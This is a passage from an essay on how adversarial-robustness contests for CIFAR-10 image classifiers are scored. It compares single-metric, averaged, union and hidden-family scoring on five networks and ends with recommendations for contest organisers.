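Scoring a fixed set of attack results in several ways can show the effect of the scoring rule by itself, which past contests could not do. Among five of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues attacked, the one that ranks first under L∞ alone ranks third on the average of three metrics and fourth when each network is scored on its weakest metric.

### What each rule measures and rewards

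Suppose organisers attack every model with several families. For an image x and a family k, let a(x, k) be 1 if the model keeps the correct label under every attack tried within that family's budget, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

single-family accuracy = average over x of a(x, k), for one chosen k

average over families = average over k of [ average over x of a(x, k) ]

union score = average over x of [ minimum over k of a(x, k) ]

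Under single-family accuracy, an entrant does best by training only against the chosen attack family. Robustness to other families earns no points, and training for it may lower the score. The E-AT method, for example, made one network much more robust overall but lowered its L∞ accuracy, so a designer aiming for an L∞ leaderboard would not have used it.

Averaging scores across attack families gives entrants a reason to work on all of them, but it also lets them offset a complete failure against one family with gains against another. They can raise their average with the least effort by focusing on whichever family is easiest to train against. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies a similar weakness in language-model leaderboards that average over many tasks. It finds that manipulating a small share of the tasks is enough to change a chosen model's result, although the average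 appears harder to manipulate after an adjustment for how much that model could improve. Tramèr and Boneh think the average shows trade-offs between families most clearly but is less suitable for security, where an attacker can pick whichever family works.

Under a union score, an image earns a point only if the model classifies it correctly under every family of attack. Entrants gain nothing by improving against a family that their model already resists, and gain most by fixing images that fail under just one. They can't rely on combining specialist models either, because Tramèr and Boneh warn that joining two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may produce a system that is robust to neither.

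Median distance needs no budget, but an entrant can raise it by improving only the images near the middle of the range, and giving up on the hardest 49% doesn't lower it. The area under the robustness curve equals the mean distance, so every image counts, but a large gain on one easy image can outweigh small gains on several hard ones. For example, moving one image from distance 1 to distance 6 adds as much area as moving five images from 1 to 2. In practice, the area also requires a budget, because organisers have to cut off the curve where labels stop being reliable. Both measures are in the units of one metric, so a contest with several metrics needs a way to convert between them.

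The remaining option is to test with attack families that organisers keep secret until entries close. Entrants then have to aim for broad robustness or guess which families the organisers have chosen.

### Five networks under the same attacks

The table applies three of these ideas to Scionis and colleagues' results, using the usual budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. It names each network after the first author of its paper. The average and the lowest figure are calculated from the other columns.

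| Network | Trained against | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | L∞ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 10.4% |
| Gowal | L∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 45.7% | 7.8% |
| Rade | L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% | 43.6% |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Jiang | L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% | 35.7% |

L∞ accuracy puts Wang's network first and Rade's third, almost 24 points behind. The average and the lowest figure both put Rade's first.

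Those two rules rank the remaining networks differently. Wang's network is only 0.4 points behind second place on the average, although L1 attacks fool it on nine images out of ten. Maini's network is last on the average but second by its lowest figure, because it has no severe weakness on any of the three metrics and no outstanding strength either. Someone who expects attackers to look for the weakest point should prefer Maini's network to Wang's, even though Wang's has the higher average.

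The average also depends on how organisers count families. If L∞ makes up more than about 46% of the average and L1 and L2 share the rest equally, Wang's network overtakes Rade's. Organisers could cause this by accident if they listed two very similar kinds of L∞ noise as separate families. If each network scored about the same on both, L∞ would make up half of the average and Wang's network would win. Each network's lowest score would barely change, because the extra score would be close to one already included.

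Rules based on distance give different answers again. Jiang's network is the only one of the five with a median L1 distance above the budget of 12, because only it has an accuracy above 50% at that budget. Gowal's network beats Wang's on area under the L∞ curve. Organisers can combine areas across metrics by averaging Scionis and colleagues' index, which expresses each area as a share of the best in their pool of models. Over L1, L2 and L∞, Rade's network averages 66.9% and Jiang's 66.4%, practically a tie. Adding L0 puts Jiang's ahead, by 65.6% to 62.7%. Organisers who drop the budget from the rule therefore still have to decide which metrics to include.

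### Why the lowest figure is not the union score

An image that survives all three families also survives the most damaging one, so the union score can't be higher than the lowest of the three accuracies. It can be much lower, because different images may fail under different attacks.

Rade's network fails on 56.4% of images under L1 and 56.0% under L∞. If these are mostly the same images, the union score is close to 43.6%. But the two shares add up to more than 100%, so the failures could cover every image, which would make the union score zero. Calculating the score requires the outcome for each image under each family. Scionis and colleagues' attacks produce these outcomes, but a table of accuracies leaves them out.

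The union score is usually close to the lowest single-norm accuracy. In the earlier comparison of seven small CIFAR-10 networks at the same budgets, it was never more than 1.7 points lower. Rade's network leads Maini's by 7.6 points, so it would probably keep first place under a true union score. However, its L1 and L∞ accuracies are almost equal, so its union score could fall further if different images fail under each. Maini's and Jiang's networks differ by only three images in 1,000, so either could come second.

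### The case for a single metric

A single metric lets a designer make a claim that one experiment can refute. Carlini and colleagues consider refutable claims a requirement of scientific work on defences. They argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, a designer who says only that a network "resists small changes" can dismiss any successful attack as too large.

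It also makes results comparable. Carlini and colleagues think it isn't useful to know that defence A does better against attack X while defence B does better against attack Y, especially if one of the attacks is weak. They recommend using the most damaging attack for each image, under the same threat model for both defences, and say that comparing an L∞ defence with an L0 defence is not meaningful. On this view, the table above is unfair to Wang's network, since its designers trained it to resist L∞ attacks and it does very well against them.

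For the five networks, running AutoAttack in all three metrics took between 2.1 and 4.2 times as many queries as running it in L∞ alone, for a total of about 13,600 to 16,300 queries per image. The increase was smallest for the two L∞-trained networks because L1 attacks broke them quickly. A fourfold increase matters to a small laboratory that tests dozens of models, but the extra computation is modest compared with what it takes to train a large network.

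Gilmer and colleagues accept that measurable rules made it easier for researchers to build on one another's work. But they object that, in practice, the best solutions came from optimising the metric directly and did not seem to carry over to other threat models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the p-norm task as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and had hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

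Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that the usual rules describe a real attacker. Papers on defences often mention someone who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over would be easier and would work on any classifier. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images and waits for a mistake. A defence that gains L∞ robustness by giving up accuracy on ordinary images makes this attack easier. In one comparison they reproduce, a defended network made fewer mistakes overall than an undefended one only if an attacker who kept to the assumed L∞ limit was present at least 7.1% of the time.

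The two papers disagree less than this suggests, and Goodfellow co-wrote both. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to justify any p-norm limit, and note that the right measure depends on the task. L0 may suit yes-or-no features, while altered malware only has to keep working. Gilmer and colleagues likewise exempt earlier spam-filter research from their criticism because it gave a realistic reason for its L0 limit.

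Carlini and colleagues' argument is convincing for a contest that tests a claim about one metric. It doesn't justify recommending the winner for general use, because a buyer who doesn't know which attack to expect has good reason to compare Wang's network with Rade's.

### Objections to the union score

The most serious objection is that organisers have to choose a budget for each family, and the choice can decide the winner. If they made the L1 budget so small that L1 attacks hardly ever worked, only L2 and L∞ would matter, and Wang's network would lead with a lowest figure of 67.8%. If they did the same to the L∞ budget, Jiang's network would lead with 51.7%. At the usual budgets, Rade's leads. So three of the five networks can come first by lowest figure, depending only on the budgets, and organisers could manipulate the true union score in the same way.

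People's judgements can put an L1 budget of 12 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a common scale, although no formula makes them equivalent. Organisers could raise each budget until a panel starts to label the altered images differently from the originals, then set it just below that point. This would make the budgets equivalent in their effect on people's labels and limit organisers' ability to favour a particular defence.

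Another objection is that increasing robustness to one family may reduce robustness to another, as it must in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task. Designers seeking a high union score might then give up protection that users need in exchange for protection that they don't. If attackers in some application can add only L∞ noise, Wang's network is a better choice than Rade's by 24 points. This is a reason to leave irrelevant families out of the union, but a weaker reason to avoid union scores where attackers have a choice, because a model that can't resist every family is still easier to fool than its best single score suggests.

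A union score can also be too generous to a defence, because it lets the attacker use only one family on each image. Tramèr and Boneh found that L∞ noise mixed with rotation did more damage than either alone. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) applied mixtures of four ordinary corruptions (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation) to 10,000 small photographs. Each corruption had six possible strengths, including zero, which gives 1,296 settings. They then looked for the most informative settings, those where no other setting lowered accuracy more or kept the images closer to the originals without doing worse on the other measure.

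With structural similarity as the measure of closeness, 27 settings qualified, and 18 of them combined two or more corruptions. With a different measure, 23 of 27 were combinations. A union score over the four separate corruptions would have missed all of these combinations.

Adding every possible combination of corruptions would be a poor remedy, however. Under structural similarity, nine of the 27 informative settings came from the 20 that used a single corruption, and only two came from the 625 that used all four, out of 1,296 settings in total. Most heavy mixtures added little, presumably because they degraded the image more than needed to cause the same errors. Arif and colleagues used a search algorithm to avoid testing every setting, but across their image, text and code tests it still had to try between 36% and 89% of the settings to find all the informative ones.

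Their results also don't show what a deliberate attacker could achieve. They applied each setting to all the images, whereas an attacker would choose the mixture separately for each image. Nor does an image's closeness to the original confirm that its label is still correct.

### Hidden families

Designers who know which families a union covers can train for all of them, however many there are. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest collecting families of changes that preserve what an image shows and holding back one or more during training, to simulate an unforeseen attack. They did not test this, but the later ImageNet-UA benchmark used a similar idea.

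Two of their own attacks on the Madry Lab's MNIST network are examples of what a hidden family might contain. One changed only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright one, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The other drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It needed no access to the network's weights, and half of the time it found an error within about six tries. The background changes were so large in every p-norm that a limit wide enough to allow them would also have allowed images of other digits. A union of p-norm limits therefore couldn't include the background attack without also accepting many false successes.

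Hidden families of random changes also make accuracy easier to measure. The usual measure of robust accuracy depends on how well an attack searches for the worst change, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that looked successful until someone used a better search. Measuring accuracy on randomly drawn lines needs no search, so the only uncertainty comes from the sample size.

The drawback of random tests is that they miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searching for it might find it. Hidden families should therefore include some attacks that adapt to the model as well as random changes.

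A family also stays hidden only until the organisers publish it. Designers can then train their defences on it, and the defences may learn to handle that one change without becoming more robust in general. Gilmer and colleagues mention that networks trained on distorted text puzzles learned to read them better than people do. So a hidden-family score is most useful the first time a family is used, and scores from different years are hard to compare if the families differ.

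### Guidance for organisers

Organisers should first write down the claim that the contest tests and use it as the name of the leaderboard. "Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of up to 8/255, by an attacker who has the weights" is clumsy but harder to misread than "most robust model". Organisers should then choose a scoring rule that fits this claim. If a product faces a known type of attacker, the score should cover the changes that this attacker can make, even if they all belong to one family. If the aim is to find the model with the fewest weaknesses, the main score should be a union score, with a separate score for hidden families. An average is useful for studying trade-offs but should not decide the winner of a security contest.

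The threat model should assume that attackers know how each defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a designer to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. The secret could be a new random number drawn for each image, but not the network's design.

Organisers should publish a reason for each budget, preferably the results of a labelling test like the one described above. For L∞ on CIFAR-10, the limit must be well below 0.2, where Carlini and colleagues say that most images become unrecognisable. Organisers should fix the budgets before entries open and report results at, say, half and twice each one, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the exact budget. They should treat the results at twice the budget with caution, since more of those images may no longer be recognisable as their labelled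 class.

The attacks within each family should differ in kind. Carlini and colleagues point out that two nearly identical gradient-based attacks add little to each other, and that testing a model only with the attack used to train it is likely to overstate its robustness. A reasonable minimum is a gradient-based attack run for many steps, a transfer attack and an attack that uses only the model's labels. Doubling the number of steps is a simple way to check whether an attack ran for long enough, since a higher success rate means that it did not.

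Standard attacks are only a start. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that most proposed defences eventually proved ineffective against stronger attacks, so someone also has to attack the leading entries individually. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes doing this for 13 published defences. The researchers read each paper for reasons why the defence might still fail, usually wrote a new loss function that gradient descent could follow, chose a method to minimise it, and revised both after each attempt. This takes skilled labour, so a contest could reserve it for the top few entries or offer a prize to outsiders who break one. Entrants should have to submit working code and trained weights so that attackers don't have to rebuild the defences. When Athalye and colleagues retested nine defences, rebuilding them took five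 times as long as attacking them.

Organisers can save computing time by stopping tests of weaker entries early. Scionis and colleagues observe that a longer attack can only lower a model's robustness curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model will rank lower in that metric and needs no further testing there. In their example, Maini's network fell below Gowal's under L∞ after a third of the full number of queries.

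Label checks should cover each family separately, because knowing a safe budget for noise doesn't help determine a safe angle of rotation. The organisers should also publish the share of images that the panel rejected in each family.

At least two hidden attack families would be sensible, including one that combines several changes. The organisers could publish a hash of the attack code before the contest opens, as the Madry Lab did for its model file. Each team should get one final run against these families, since repeated scores would let entrants tune their models to attacks they can't see. After the contest, the organisers should release the code and choose new families for the next round.

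The published results should include accuracy on unaltered images, along with accuracy and a robustness curve for each attack family. A file with the smallest successful change found for each image in each family would be the most useful. Anyone could then calculate the union score, the median or the area, or try different budgets, without attacking the models again.

Finally, the organisers should publish rankings under several other rules next to the official one, and repeat them with each family left out in turn. If the same model stays first throughout, they can reasonably call it the most robust entry against the attacks they tried. If the winner changes, as it does among the five networks above, they should say which model wins under each rule and by how much. They should report a lead of a few images in 1,000 as a tie.
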